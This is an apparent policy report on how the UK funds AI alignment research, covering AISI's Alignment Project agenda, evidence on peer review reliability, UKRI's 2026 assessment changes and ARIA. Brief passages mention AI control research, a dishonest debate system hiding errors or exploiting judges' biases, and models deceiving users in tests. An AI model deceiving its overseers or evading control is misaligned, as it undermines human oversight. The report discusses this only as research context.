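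### Choosing an agenda takes a side

The Alignment Project's agenda is the work of AISI's researchers, and no minister had to defend it. AISI's *The Alignment Project Research Agenda* has 11 areas:

- information theory and cryptography
- computational complexity theory
- economic theory and game theory
- probabilistic methods
- learning theory
- evaluation and guarantees in reinforcement learning
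- cognitive science
- interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model
- benchmark design and evaluation
- methods for post-training and elicitation, which adjust a trained model or draw out its full abilities
- AI control, which aims to stop a model doing harm even if it tries to

Most of these headings are ordinary academic subjects, so the list seems to favour nobody, but the questions under them are less neutral. Many concern scalable oversight, which is the problem of how to reward an AI system for the right behaviour when the task is too hard for people to judge the result efficiently. Suppose a model designs a computer chip with billions of components. No engineer could check the whole design, and an overseer who rewarded whatever looked good might teach the model to produce convincing designs instead of sound ones.

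Irving and colleagues proposed debate as one solution in 2018. Two AI systems argue about a question, and a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. Only one system can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. The hope is that a judge can settle a dispute about one step of an argument even if she could not have found the answer herself. The method could fail if a dishonest system hid its error in an argument too long to search, or if the systems learned to exploit people's biases.

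AISI admitted that its agenda was uneven. On The Alignment Project's forum page, for example, it said that "lots of the alignment questions focus on scalable oversight / debate". It asked readers not to treat the amount of detail on a topic as a sign of its importance, and promised to cover other areas in as much detail. The 2026 introduction on the fund's website repeats the general warning but omits the sentence about debate.

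AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory* lists ten open problems on improving debate, nine of which concern prover-estimator debate, a version of the method from 2025. Under a heading for entirely new approaches, it lists no problems, only three reading suggestions. Some of this imbalance was unavoidable, because nobody can write open problems for an idea that nobody has had. But applicants had 500 words to describe their problem, and they had to persuade reviewers that their plan was feasible. Those who started from one of the ten debate problems already had a good part of that case.

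Debate also appears in the agenda under learning theory and economics. AISI's *Economic Theory and Game Theory* invited economists to work out the assumptions under which debate fails, so a critic could win a grant by showing that debate does not work. Someone who thought debate irrelevant to the real danger could still apply, since AISI welcomed ideas from outside the list, but would have had less to build on.

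AISI considered debate one of the most promising approaches to scalable oversight, though it acknowledged that every existing version falls short in some way. That view is defensible, but other competent people would have written a different agenda. Shafi Goldwasser, one of the fund's advisers, co-founded the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI). Its founders want designers to specify safety properties in advance and then prove that a mechanism provides them, as cryptographers do. They accept that testing is crucial for finding failures but argue that it cannot rule out a whole class of them.

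Resolution's founders also want more theory, but they expect their proofs to rest on simplified assumptions and plan to check them by experiment. They think most safety research at AI companies has "collapsed into too few total bets", most of them purely experimental. Researchers at those companies could reply that a theorem about an idealised learner proves little about the models people use, and that experiments on actual models have found real faults. A funder cannot settle the argument by comparing published plans, because some organisations have none. When Arb Research reviewed the field in 2025, it found no public alignment agenda at OpenAI.

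People with these different views would judge the same result differently. Suppose a team halves the rate at which a model deceives users in a standard test. An experimentalist might call that clear progress. Someone at RESI might ask whether the team had removed the tendency to deceive or only the cases the test covered. Zico Kolter, another of the fund's advisers, wrote on AISI's website that the general goals of alignment may be simple to state but a lot of research was still needed "to make these objectives concrete".

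In 2010 Willetts left each research council to set priorities within its own budget. That works well when a profession broadly agrees on what good research looks like, because it then matters little which members sit on the council. Alignment researchers lack that agreement, so a minister who leaves the agenda to experts still largely determines it by choosing the experts.

### When one topic means a few teams

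An alignment topic can be so narrow that everyone in the field could guess who will win the funding, whereas a minister who makes cancer a priority could be helping any of thousands of research groups. AISI's *Learning Theory* repeatedly mentions singular learning theory, a mathematical approach to how neural networks learn, as a possible way to detect and predict sudden changes during training. According to Resolution, the research group Timaeus pioneered the theory's use in alignment. Anyone could apply to a funding call limited to that theory, but Timaeus and its collaborators would be the clear favourites.

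AISI's *Probabilistic Methods* similarly lists "scientist-AI" among its techniques. LawZero, which takes this approach, later won a grant. AISI need not have had a winner in mind, because anyone surveying the field would have come across LawZero's work.

Economics is different because information design and mechanism design are established subjects, and researchers at many universities could have competed for the grants. AISI cited Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris on both subjects, and they too won a grant. AISI organised its agenda around academic disciplines, which made it less likely that only one team would work on a topic. The 800 applications, an average of more than 70 per area, suggest that this worked. But only 101 proposals reached the final stage, an average of about nine in each area, competing for five or six grants.

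Fewer people can lead a project than apply for one. Resolution's founders called the shortage of experienced researchers one of the bottlenecks to spending money on alignment, and admitted that their own recruitment might make it worse. Stanford MS&E reported that Stanford's Ben Van Roy is involved in two of the Alignment Project's 60 grants. Resolution has not fixed its research areas because the final selection will depend on which research directors join, so its strategy will follow from its choice of people.

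The field's biggest grant combined the choice of strategy with the choice of project. Coefficient Giving, the charity formerly called Open Philanthropy, gave Resolution $160 million, more than four times the value of the whole Alignment Project. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* calls it the charity's largest ever grant for AI safety. The charity chose an approach to alignment, an organisation to pursue it and a scientist to lead it. A private funder is free to do that, but a minister who did the same with a research council's budget would be choosing a project as well as a priority.

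### Safety research that makes AI more capable

Silverstein and Ganguli's project is meant to make AI training easier to steer, but AISI said they would also test whether changing part of the model could "speed up convergence and improve performance". If the project succeeds, developers may get safer models, and may also get better ones for less money.

Answers to several questions in the agenda could also help a company build stronger models. Under learning theory, AISI asked why some batch sizes and learning rates work better than others. Batch size is how much data a model processes at each step of training, and learning rate controls how far the model adjusts in response. AISI also asked what determines how fast models improve as developers add computing power.

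AISI had a good reason to ask, arguing that developers who do not understand training cannot steer it and will keep building more powerful systems by trial and error. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is also a well-known precedent. People compare a model's answers, and developers train the model to give the kind people prefer. Resolution's founders call this today's primary alignment technique and credit Irving with an important early role in establishing it. The technique also made language models much more useful, which helped companies sell them and raise money for more capable ones.

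Research on misuse raises the same difficulty. AISI builds its own AI agents around a model to learn the most that the model can do. AISI says one of these agents had the best known score on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, and placed third among general-purpose agents on a test of software engineering. The institute needs strong agents because weak ones would make models seem safer than they are. But an attacker could use the same methods, and AISI does not publish all of its work. Resolution plans to publish openly by default, after checking whether a result could be used for harm.

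A specialist can estimate how much a project would speed up AI development, but whether public money should fund that speed-up is a policy question. British ministers want AI to raise economic growth, so they might see a better optimiser as an added benefit, while a government that wanted AI to develop more slowly would see it as a drawback. None of the Alignment Project's five criteria addresses this question, so reviewers had no published guidance on which view to take.

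The line between strategy and projects hardly matters for most proposals. A grant of £450,000 adds very little to what AI companies already spend on making training more efficient, and it may pay for safety work that they would neglect. But if an exceptional proposal might make training ten times cheaper, reviewers would want guidance from someone with political authority, and a minister who gave it would be taking part in a project decision. Ministers could set a general policy in advance, though they would have to write it without knowing what researchers would propose.

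### Research that outpaces its budget

The 2025 Spending Review led to a planned AISI budget that runs to March 2030. The Alignment Project's agenda dates from July 2025, and within a year some of the people who ran the fund thought the way to do the research had changed. Resolution's founders pointed to the rapid improvement of AI coding agents since late 2025 and to recent mathematics by AI systems, including the refutation of a conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points. They concluded that AI might now be able to do part of alignment research itself. An applicant who had budgeted for a mathematician's salary in September 2025 might, by the following summer, have preferred to buy computing time.

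AISI had already seen its field change quickly. In *Our Research Agenda*, it wrote that people who test AI models had needed to "radically adapt" their approach over two years as the models' performance jumped. Irving recalled that when AISI began its work on AI control, no developer had control measures in place, so its researchers had to simulate defences to attack. By the time he left, OpenAI and Anthropic were both using monitoring systems of this kind.

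If ministers set budgets for several years at a time, someone below them has to change research priorities between budgets. An official who moves £5 million from interpretability to automated research may have to close one call for proposals, open another and rewrite the agenda in a single decision. Under the Haldane principle, ministers would expect to decide the strategic part and leave the rest to reviewers. In practice the official may decide both, because waiting for ministers or reviewers would delay the change by months.

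Private funders can act faster than governments. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* reports that the process took six weeks from the first conversation to confirmation. Coefficient Giving did not have to settle everything at the start, because it made $52 million of the money depend on whether Resolution hired successfully and how much computing power it needed. AISI took nearly seven months from opening its call to announcing the winners, but its slower process let 800 groups compete.

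### How much depends on the agenda?

The Alignment Project's £27 million, spread evenly over the 11 areas, would give each about £2.5 million, enough for five or six projects at the average grant of £450,000. AISI divided three of the areas (complexity theory, economics and learning theory) into a total of at least 17 smaller topics. If it divided the other eight about as finely, the agenda has 60 or more topics, and the fund could afford roughly one project on each. Reviewers who gave two grants to one topic would probably leave another with nothing. By picking the best proposals, they would also be deciding which lines of research went ahead, though they might not realise it.

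If its grants averaged the same as the Alignment Project's, UKRI's £815 million applicant-led budget for 2026–27 would pay for about 1,800 projects. One mistaken grant would waste less than 0.1 per cent of the money, compared with 1.7 per cent at the Alignment Project. UKRI also doesn't have to write a single agenda for all this research, because researchers in every discipline propose their own subjects.

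An invented example shows when the choice of area matters more than the choice of project. Suppose a funder must pick one of four research areas, where the average project is worth 1, 2, 3 and 10 respectively. In each area, the best projects are worth 1 more than that area's average and the worst are worth 1 less. Now suppose a second funder must pick from four areas that all have an average of 4, with projects that vary by 3 either way.

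| How the funder chooses | Average value when areas are worth 1, 2, 3 and 10 | Average value when every area is worth 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Random area, random projects | 4 | 4 |
| Random area, best projects | 5 | 7 |
| Best area, random projects | 10 | 4 |
| Best area, best projects | 11 | 7 |

When the areas are unequal, a perfect review panel raises the average value from 4 to 5, while choosing the right area raises it from 4 to 10. When the areas are equal, a perfect panel raises the value from 4 to 7, and the choice of area makes no difference. The Haldane principle protects the choice of projects, which matters most when areas are about equally promising and projects differ widely. When the areas are very unequal, a minister could follow the principle completely and still lose most of the value by choosing the wrong priority.

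An adviser choosing the area does not have to be right every time. Suppose the adviser picks the best area with probability *p* and otherwise picks one of the other three at random. With random projects, the best area has a value of 10 and the other three average 2, so the expected value is 10*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 8*p*. A review panel that selects projects perfectly in a random area has an expected value of 5, so the adviser does more good whenever *p* is above 3/8.

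A funder with no idea which area is best can divide the money equally among all four and pick the best projects in each. That yields 5, the same as the average result of choosing one area at random and picking its best projects. But choosing a single area at random carries a three-in-four chance of getting 4 or less, a risk the funder avoids by spreading the money. Spreading it also lets the funder see which area is doing well and direct later money there.

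Areas of alignment research may well differ greatly in value. If one approach keeps highly capable systems under control and the others fail, the choice of approach will matter far more than the choice between two good projects within it. But nobody currently knows which area is worth 10. A specialist in debate might put debate at 10, while a specialist in cryptography might put it at 1. Both would think it very important to choose the right agenda, but they would choose different ones. Irving's view that no single approach is very likely to work is a reason to spread the money, as AISI largely did.

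Progress in AI could make the choice of area matter even more. If AI systems do more of the proving and experimenting, projects on the same question will differ less in how well researchers carry them out, so more of a project's value will depend on the question. Resolution's founders thought AI systems still lagged behind the best researchers in judging which theorems are worth proving.

### Is alignment different from medicine, defence or climate research?

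Funders of other kinds of research might recognize these difficulties. Scientists argued for decades about whether the protein amyloid was the right target in Alzheimer's disease, so a funder who gave amyloid priority was taking a side. A rare disease may have only two or three expert teams in the country. Virologists who alter a virus to learn how it could become more dangerous may help someone else make it so. Few groups study ways to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, and some critics oppose even small experiments because they might weaken the pressure to cut emissions. In 2020, the pandemic changed medical research priorities within weeks.

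None of the four difficulties is unique to alignment, and medical funders cope with them while leaving individual grants to reviewers. Defence ministries, however, deal with similar problems mainly by deciding for themselves what research they need, which is Rothschild's customer model rather than Haldane's.

Alignment seems unusual in how hard it is to find out that an agenda was wrong. Scientists on opposite sides of the amyloid dispute could give patients a drug that removed the protein and measure whether the patients declined more slowly. A mistaken medical agenda can survive for years, but trial results eventually count against it. Alignment researchers can test their methods on today's models, but they want methods that will also work on far more capable systems, perhaps more capable than the people judging them. Resolution's founders want reasons to believe that good behaviour in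 training and testing will carry over to situations that researchers cannot easily control. If it does not, the first clear evidence could be a serious accident. Nuclear strategists have a similar problem, since nobody can test a theory of deterrence by fighting a nuclear war.

Alignment researchers also depend unusually heavily on companies, because a few developers own the most advanced AI models. A climate scientist, by contrast, can measure the atmosphere without an oil company's permission. Resolution's founders expect those developers to withhold some models from outside groups that have not invested heavily in security, and gave this as one reason for building a large organisation. If a public funder writes an agenda that requires the newest models, only the few teams that developers trust can do the work, even if anyone can apply.

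## How well does peer review choose projects, and would it work for AI safety?

The Haldane principle assumes that experts who assess research proposals will pick better projects than ministers would. The main studies of peer review test only part of this assumption. They compare reviewers with one another or with chance, and most come from medicine and machine learning.

### Do reviewers agree with one another?

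If two qualified reviewers reach opposite verdicts on the same proposal, whether it gets funded depends on which of them the funder asked. In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) studied this by copying the review process of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research. They had 43 reviewers score and criticise applications from a set of 25. The reviewers did not agree on which applications were better, either in their scores or in their written comments.

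Pier explained in the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great* that each reviewer was very consistent in turning weaknesses into a score, but that reviewers differed in how they did this. A list of three weaknesses might get a poor score from one reviewer and a respectable one from another.

The NIH had eventually funded every proposal in Pier's study, some straight away and others after revision, according to Biocompare's *Study Recommends Modified Lottery for NIH Grant Funding*. The study therefore shows only that reviewers failed to tell excellent applications from good ones, which is much harder than spotting bad ones. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise* found that pairs of reviewers agreed on whether to fund 81 to 82 per cent of the weaker applications, but only 33 to 35 per cent of the top-scoring ones.

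British figures are similar. *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (Thelwall, Pride and colleagues, 2026) uses the scores for 2,267 applications for applicant-led funding from two research councils, one for engineering and physical sciences and one for economic and social research. The scores of any two reviewers correlated at 0.24 on average, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relationship. Members of the final panels agreed more, at 0.38, but they had seen the reviewers' scores before giving their own, so their opinions were not independent.

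A funder can compensate for unreliable reviewers by assigning more of them to each application. If two reviewers' scores correlate at *r*, a standard formula gives the reliability of an average of *n* reviewers' scores as *nr* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*). At the British figure of 0.24, the average has a reliability of 0.49 with three reviewers and 0.76 with ten. Researchers usually call 0.75 good, meaning that three-quarters of the variation in scores comes from the applications themselves. In *Why do reviewers disagree?*, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) calculated from earlier studies that funders would need between 6 and 15 reviewers per application to reach 0.75.

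Researchers analysed 134,991 reviews at four Norwegian funders and found that reliability averaged between 0.50 and 0.65. Only about 3 per cent of the disagreement came from reviewers who were habitually harsh or generous, so a funder would gain little by retraining or removing them. Most of it came from how individual reviewers reacted to particular applications. Specialists chosen for their knowledge of the subject disagreed slightly more than general panel members, although the researchers had predicted the opposite.

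The European Union's Marie Curie fellowships and training grants provide contrary evidence. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* (Pina, Hren and Marušić, 2015) found that, across nearly 25,000 proposals, the three reviewers of a typical proposal scored it within a few points of their average on a 100-point scale. That is a good result, but reviewers can agree without producing useful scores. If every reviewer gave every proposal about 85, they would agree almost perfectly, but the funder could not use the scores to choose between proposals.

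### Running the same competition twice

Machine learning is the field closest to AI safety, and its researchers publish mainly through conferences that review papers competitively. In 2014 and 2021 the organisers of NeurIPS, one of the largest, had two committees independently review the same submissions, about a tenth of the total. A finished paper should be easier to judge than a research plan, so these experiments probably overstate how well peer review would choose which research to fund.

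Cortes and Lawrence (2021) reported in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* that the committees disagreed on 43 of 166 papers, or 26 per cent, in 2014. In 2021 they disagreed on 203 of 882, or 23 per cent, whereas random decisions would have produced 35 per cent disagreement. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) concluded in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* that the process had stayed about as consistent while submissions grew more than fivefold.

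A more recent study suggests that growth has since harmed peer review at ICLR, another leading conference. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker, 2026) fitted a statistical model to five years of public first-round scores and used it to simulate a second round of reviewing.

| Competition | Evidence | Share of accepted papers that a second review would also accept | Share expected by chance |
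|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2014 | 166 papers, two committees | 51% | 26% |
| NeurIPS 2021 | 882 papers, two committees | 49% | 23% |
| ICLR 2023 | Model of 4,833 papers | 56% | 32% |
| ICLR 2027 | Model of 40,458 papers | 47% | 32% |

Reviewers clearly do better than chance, but about half of the winners in each competition won partly because of who reviewed their work. The ICLR figures leave out the discussion that follows the first scores, though that discussion may not help much. At NeurIPS in 2021, the two committees' average scores correlated at 0.575 before discussion and 0.586 after it.

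Peer review becomes more arbitrary as the competition becomes more selective. In 2021, two NeurIPS committees reviewed some of the same papers and chose a few for special presentation. One committee picked 29 of these shared papers and the other picked 25, but they agreed on only three. The Alignment Project funded about one application in thirteen. If its reviewers were as inconsistent as those at NeurIPS, a second group of reviewers would probably have chosen fewer than half of the 60 winners.

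### Do high scores predict good research?

Agreement among reviewers is useful only if they are right. Cortes and Lawrence pointed out that two committees could agree perfectly by judging each paper on its number of references, and both be wrong.

The biggest test of whether reviewers' scores predict results is a 2015 study by the economists Danielle Li and Leila Agha, who followed more than 130,000 NIH grants awarded between 1980 and 2008. Grants with scores one standard deviation worse, about ten places on the NIH's percentile scale, had 15 per cent fewer citations, 19 per cent fewer high-impact papers and 14 per cent fewer patents. These figures account for each applicant's past publications, grants and university, so reviewers were learning something from the proposal that they could not have got from a CV.

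Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalysed the same data but kept only the 102,740 grants that had scored in the top 20 per cent, because the NIH now seldom funds anything below that. Within this group, scores explained about 1 per cent of the variation in results. If the NIH had funded only the better-scoring half of these grants, a project that ended up in the more cited half would have had a 58 per cent chance of being funded, compared with 50 per cent under random selection.

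The two studies are compatible. Reviewers can separate strong applications from mediocre ones but have great difficulty ranking the strong ones. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* adds that reviewers may be able to pick out the top 2 per cent, though this could also be because famous scientists attract both high scores and citations. Peer review is therefore good enough for a funder that can support half of its applicants, but one that can support only a tenth must choose among the strong applications, where scores are least informative.

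Neither study could follow the applications that the NIH turned down. This is a serious gap, because a funder cannot tell whether it chose well without knowing what the rejected applicants would have done with the money. Some find money elsewhere, but *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) cites an estimate that researchers abandon between a third and a half of rejected proposals.

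When the US government gave science extra money after the financial crisis, the NIH's heart and lung institute funded 165 projects that it would otherwise have rejected (Wang, 2026, *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*). These projects received about as many citations per dollar as 458 that had qualified normally. This fits the idea that scores near the cut-off carry little information, although a comparison this small could have missed a real difference.

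Rejected conference papers are easier to track, because authors can publish them elsewhere. Cortes and Lawrence traced 680 papers that NeurIPS rejected in 2014 and found that those with higher scores later had more citations. Among the 414 accepted papers, scores had no relationship with citations. Wang studied 10,625 papers that ICLR rejected between 2017 and 2024 to see which ones a funder with a few extra places should choose. Choosing the papers with the highest average scores worked clearly better than choosing at random. Choosing papers that one reviewer liked much more than the others did worked about as well as a lottery.

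All these studies measure success by citations or publications, which are a poor measure of whether research makes AI safer. A proof that a popular safety method cannot work may save companies from relying on it and still receive few citations, because people stop writing about the method. A new test of models' abilities can receive thousands of citations from developers who use it to advertise better products. If a project helps one company fix a dangerous fault, outsiders may never hear of it. Even a perfect correlation between reviewers' scores and citations would not show whether the reviewers' choices had made AI safer.

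### Are reviewers fair to unusual ideas?

Boudreau and colleagues ran a peer review experiment at a US medical school that was awarding grants for research on endocrine (hormone-related) disease. They recruited 142 researchers and randomly assigned each of them 15 of the 150 proposals, making 2,130 reviewer-proposal pairs. Reviewers did not know who had written the proposals or who else was assessing them. Because the assignment was random, differences between specialists' and outsiders' assessments could not come from specialists having received worse proposals.

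Reviewers gave lower scores to proposals close to their own expertise, probably because specialists notice more faults. The closest reviewers scored proposals 1.1 points lower on a ten-point scale than the most distant ones, enough to move a proposal by more than 30 places on average. Highly novel proposals also scored badly, though a modest amount of novelty helped. The researchers could not rule out that the most novel ideas really were worse on average.

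*Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?* (Azoulay and Greenblatt, 2025) examines applications to renew more than 100,000 NIH grants. It measures risk in four ways, including how far researchers had moved from their previous work and how much they stood out from others in the field. On every measure, riskier grants were markedly less likely to be renewed, and the penalty was largest for new investigators.

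These results matter for alignment because the Alignment Project set out to attract newcomers with unfamiliar methods. An alignment researcher might mark down a physicist's idea for training safer models because it seemed very novel. The idea might also gain marks if nobody on the panel knew enough physics to see its flaws. A proposal on debate, in which two AI systems argue before a judge, would go to reviewers who knew the method's weaknesses. If a funder ranked both proposals in one list, their scores would reflect differences between the reviewers as much as differences between the projects.

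### Finding enough reviewers without a stake

UKRI has a large pool of people who can tell whether a machine-learning experiment is sound, but far fewer who can tell whether it matters for keeping advanced AI systems under control. Organisations such as Resolution also want to hire those few.

Reviewing would take a noticeable amount of researchers' time. Arbuzov and colleagues allowed three hours for each conference review. At that rate, three reviews of each of the Alignment Project's 800 applications would have taken 3.6 working years, and ten reviews each would have taken 12. Grant proposals may well take longer to review. AISI avoided most of this work for outside reviewers by having its own staff make most of the rejections.

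A funder could instead use more reviewers from neighbouring subjects, but Boudreau and colleagues' results suggest a limit to this. Experts closest to a proposal's subject scored harshly, but their rankings seemed more meaningful than the average scores of a larger, less expert group, especially among the best proposals. Non-specialists could remove many of the weak applications, leaving specialists to compare the strongest.

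Many of the specialists have ties to AI companies, including two of the Alignment Project's seven advisers. AI companies also helped pay for the Alignment Project, so their money may partly fund the researchers on its 60 projects, who would be obvious reviewers for the next competition.

A reviewer who works for an AI company might mark down a study that could embarrass her employer, or favour one that would do the company's work for free. She would also read rivals' unpublished ideas. Funders normally ask reviewers to withdraw when they have a conflict of interest. This works if the conflict concerns one application from a colleague, but less well if a proposal would test every leading developer's models, because then every reviewer who works for one of those developers has a conflict.

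Boudreau and colleagues found no sign that private interests explained their reviewers' scores. That is mildly reassuring, but those reviewers were academics at a single institution who did not know whose work they were judging. A reviewer who works for an AI company and owns shares in it has much more at stake, and in a small field she can often guess who wrote a proposal.

A panel that excludes everyone with company links loses people who know which safety problems have already been solved and which methods fail on the newest models. It might then fund a project that repeats unpublished work. A sensible compromise would be to let company researchers comment on feasibility and have others score the proposals.

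### What more reviewers cannot fix

Thelwall and colleagues noted that in fields with competing paradigms, reviewers' scores may depend heavily on whether a proposal fits their beliefs. Alignment is such a field, since its researchers are divided between those who trust experiments and those who want proofs.

Adding reviewers reduces accidental disagreement, but it does not help a minority school of thought. Suppose 30 per cent of qualified reviewers share a proposal's basic approach and would support it, while the rest would oppose it. The chance that a randomly chosen panel has a majority in favour is 22 per cent with three reviewers and 10 per cent with nine. The larger panel is more consistent because it rejects such proposals more often. Cortes and Lawrence warned of this problem, writing that some variation in decisions could stop a conference from always discriminating against one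 type of paper. If nobody knows which approach to alignment is right, a little inconsistency may be useful.

Reviewers must also judge research whose value depends on what future AI systems are like. For example, a method for detecting deception might work only if models continue to reason in text that people can read. Two reviewers might agree that the project has a 50 per cent chance of success if models do so. If one reviewer thinks this is 80 per cent likely and the other 10 per cent, they will put the project's overall chances at 40 and 5 per cent. The applicant cannot settle this by writing a better proposal, because the reviewers disagree about the future of AI and not about the proposal itself.

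At NeurIPS in 2021, two committees read the same 882 papers and agreed far less about which might be harmful than about which were good. Reviewers could flag a paper for a separate ethics check. One committee flagged 23 papers and the other 22, but only three papers were on both lists. However, the task was new and the guidance uncertain, and an ethical concern about a paper is different from the safety value of a project.

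### UKRI's changes of 2026

On 10 September 2026 UKRI announced eight changes to how it assesses applications, starting in October. It said very high numbers of applications had led to intense competition and low success rates, and that generative AI could help people write and review applications. In July it had promised to halve its processing times by 2031. The target for applicant-led proposals is 90 days, according to Times Higher Education's *UKRI to accelerate research grant funding decisions* (2026). This implies they now take about six months.

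It is hard to say how much of the rise in applications is due to AI. In *the challenges of grant assessment reform*, Salmon (2026) also blamed tighter finances, which push researchers and universities to apply for more grants. AI may also affect who wins them. A researcher quoted in Northwestern University's *chatbots are changing who wins research grants study finds* (2026) suggested that AI-assisted drafting helps American proposals fit reviewers' preference for safe projects that will produce several papers. If so, AI would strengthen the bias against novelty and make proposals harder to tell apart.

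The most important change for a small field is distributed peer review, in which the applicants to a competition review one another's proposals. UKRI plans to use it more often for competitions that attract many applications. UKRI's *Distributed Peer Review* describes a £5 million competition for adventurous biology in which applicants' reviews decided which proposals went to an independent expert panel. The Research on Research Institute's *Democratising funding evaluation can slash the time* reported that an earlier trial more than halved review time.

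The method also supplies reviewers in proportion to the number of applications. Wonkhe's *Metascience comes of age* reports that the reliability of scores in UKRI's trial rose from 0.4 with three reviewers to 0.7 with nine, and that nine reviewers are exceptionally hard to find by the usual route. If each of the Alignment Project's 800 applicant groups had read nine proposals, every proposal would have had nine reviews. At three hours per proposal, each group would have spent 27 hours reviewing. The reviews would also have given comments to the about 700 applicants who got no individual feedback from AISI.

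Applicants who review each other's proposals might mark down their rivals, but in a large competition they would gain almost nothing by it. If one of 800 applicants for 60 grants could get all nine proposals she reviewed rejected, she would free less than one grant on average, and her own chance of winning would rise by less than 0.1 percentage points. In a call so narrow that only ten teams apply, however, every proposal an applicant reviews is a serious competitor. Distributed review therefore suits a broad call for alignment research much better than one on a single technique.

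The other difficulty is that many applicants in a broad alignment competition would be newcomers, who could assess mathematics or economics but would have little idea which alignment problems matter. The most popular school of thought would also have the most votes. The Volkswagen Foundation tried the method alongside an ordinary panel, and the two sets of choices overlapped only partly, according to Social Science Space's *Could Distributed Peer Review Better Decide Grant Funding?* (2025). Two ordinary panels also often disagree, so the limited overlap does not show that the applicants chose badly.

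UKRI will also test letting its own staff reject applications before any researcher reads them. The evidence partly supports this, since reviewers agree most about weak applications. But staff may mistake a very unusual idea for a weak one. Letting them reject applications also moves away from Willetts's rule that researchers should choose the projects, though section 103 would probably allow it.

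Another trial will have AI systems assess old applications and compare their conclusions with UKRI's decisions. Thelwall and colleagues have already tried something similar. Their best model's scores had a correlation of 0.19 with individual reviewers' scores, not far below the 0.24 between reviewers, but only 0.14 with panel members' scores. They used fairly small models that could run on a secure computer without internet access, and gave them only part of each application, so the strongest current systems might do considerably better.

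Even if AI matched past decisions very closely, this would show only that it can imitate reviewers, including their dislike of risk. AI safety applicants would also have good reason to object if UKRI used a company's model to assess a proposal to expose faults in that model, even if the assessment was fair.

Some of the changes reduce the number of applications or awards. UKRI will more often limit how many proposals a university may submit, and Salmon noted that universities may be less experienced than funders at choosing among proposals. UKRI will also concentrate money for government priorities, which include AI, on bigger and longer grants. Couch (2026), in *Understanding Changes to the UKRI Funding Strategy*, welcomed the stability but feared that fewer awards would leave researchers fewer ways to become independent. For AI safety, fewer awards would also make each choice between rival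 approaches matter more.

UKRI will also try scoring different qualities separately and giving each a weight. That could help with alignment proposals, because reviewers could agree that a project was well designed but disagree about whether it addressed a real danger. But someone has to choose the weights, and that is a strategic decision that will affect every project. A funder might, for example, count importance for half the score and scientific quality for a quarter.

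How much faster review helps depends on the project. A proof that a safety method cannot work will be nearly as valuable three months later. A study of how a particular model behaves may be worthless once the developer has replaced that model, so even a 90-day decision could come too late. Coefficient Giving agreed its grant to Resolution in six weeks, so even if UKRI met its target, it would still be slower than that private funder was.

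Faster review can also make decisions worse. To handle a surge in submissions in 2027, ICLR cut the number of reviews per paper from around four to about three and simplified its scoring scale. According to Arbuzov and colleagues' model, these two changes caused most of that year's loss of accuracy in selection. UKRI will make the same mistake if it meets its target by asking fewer people to read each proposal.

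### Why keep peer review?

Peer review can be inaccurate and still be worth keeping if it works better than other ways of choosing projects, and the studies show that it beats chance. It also identifies weak work fairly well, which matters in AI safety because a badly designed test can give false confidence in a dangerous system. It fails mostly in choosing among good projects, where a mistake matters less because the funder still gets a good project. Some funders therefore have reviewers remove the weak proposals and then choose among the rest by lottery.

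None of these studies compares reviewers with ministers. A minister is unlikely to judge a theorem about machine learning better than a mathematician would, but she might not do much worse at choosing between two excellent proposals that mathematicians can't separate either. Keeping her out of that choice therefore needs a justification other than accuracy.

One reason is that politicians' errors are likely to follow a pattern. Reviewers who reject a good proposal by chance may accept it next year. But if a minister rejects it because it might embarrass the government, next year's application will fail for the same reason, and other researchers will learn not to apply. AI safety research could embarrass the British government, which is installing AI systems and wants the industry to grow. Peer review also protects ministers from lobbying, because they can truthfully tell a company or local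 university that the decision on a grant is not theirs.

Peer review also gives losing applicants a reason to accept the result. They may think the reviewers were wrong, but they know that people with relevant training read their proposal and that rivals could not win through political connections. A funder whose reviewers disagree as much as those at the NIH should not claim to have found the best projects, though it can still say it applied the same rules to every applicant.

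That defence is weaker in AI safety, where researchers have to worry about the favour of companies as well as politicians. Keeping ministers out of project selection doesn't stop companies from influencing a panel whose members mostly work for AI developers or depend on their money. A funder could fill more of its panel seats with cryptographers, statisticians and engineers without those ties. Based on Boudreau and colleagues' evidence, they would probably be less accurate than specialists at identifying the best proposals, so the funder would gain independence but lose some accuracy.

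## Can a programme director do better than a review panel?

At ARIA, a single programme director does the work that a research council divides between officials and reviewers. The government took the model from the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), whose early work included a precursor of satellite navigation and the network that became the basis of the internet.

The UK government's *Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA)* (2021), a policy statement, explains the model with an invented example. An industrial engineer applies to ARIA with an idea for a flying personal vehicle. Within weeks she gets £50,000 to develop a fuller proposal over three months. If ARIA likes it, it hires her and gives her £20 million over five years. She commissions research on light materials from universities and on fuel from groups of academics and companies. Each decision needs approval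 only from the head of her office and the chief executive, and she can stop a project when new evidence counts against it. ARIA's leaders decide whether to use peer review at all.

### What the law lets ministers do

The *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022* gives ministers far less control over ARIA than they have over UKRI.

| Subject | Ministers' powers over ARIA |
|---|---|
| Money | They make grants and may attach conditions |
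| Research | They may give directions only in the interests of national security |
| Board | They appoint the chair and most other non-executive members, and may remove them |
| Executives | They appointed the first chief executive; they may block or remove later executives only on national security grounds |
| Information | They may demand it, with exceptions for personal data and legal advice |
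| Abolition | Not before February 2032, and only if both Houses of Parliament agree |

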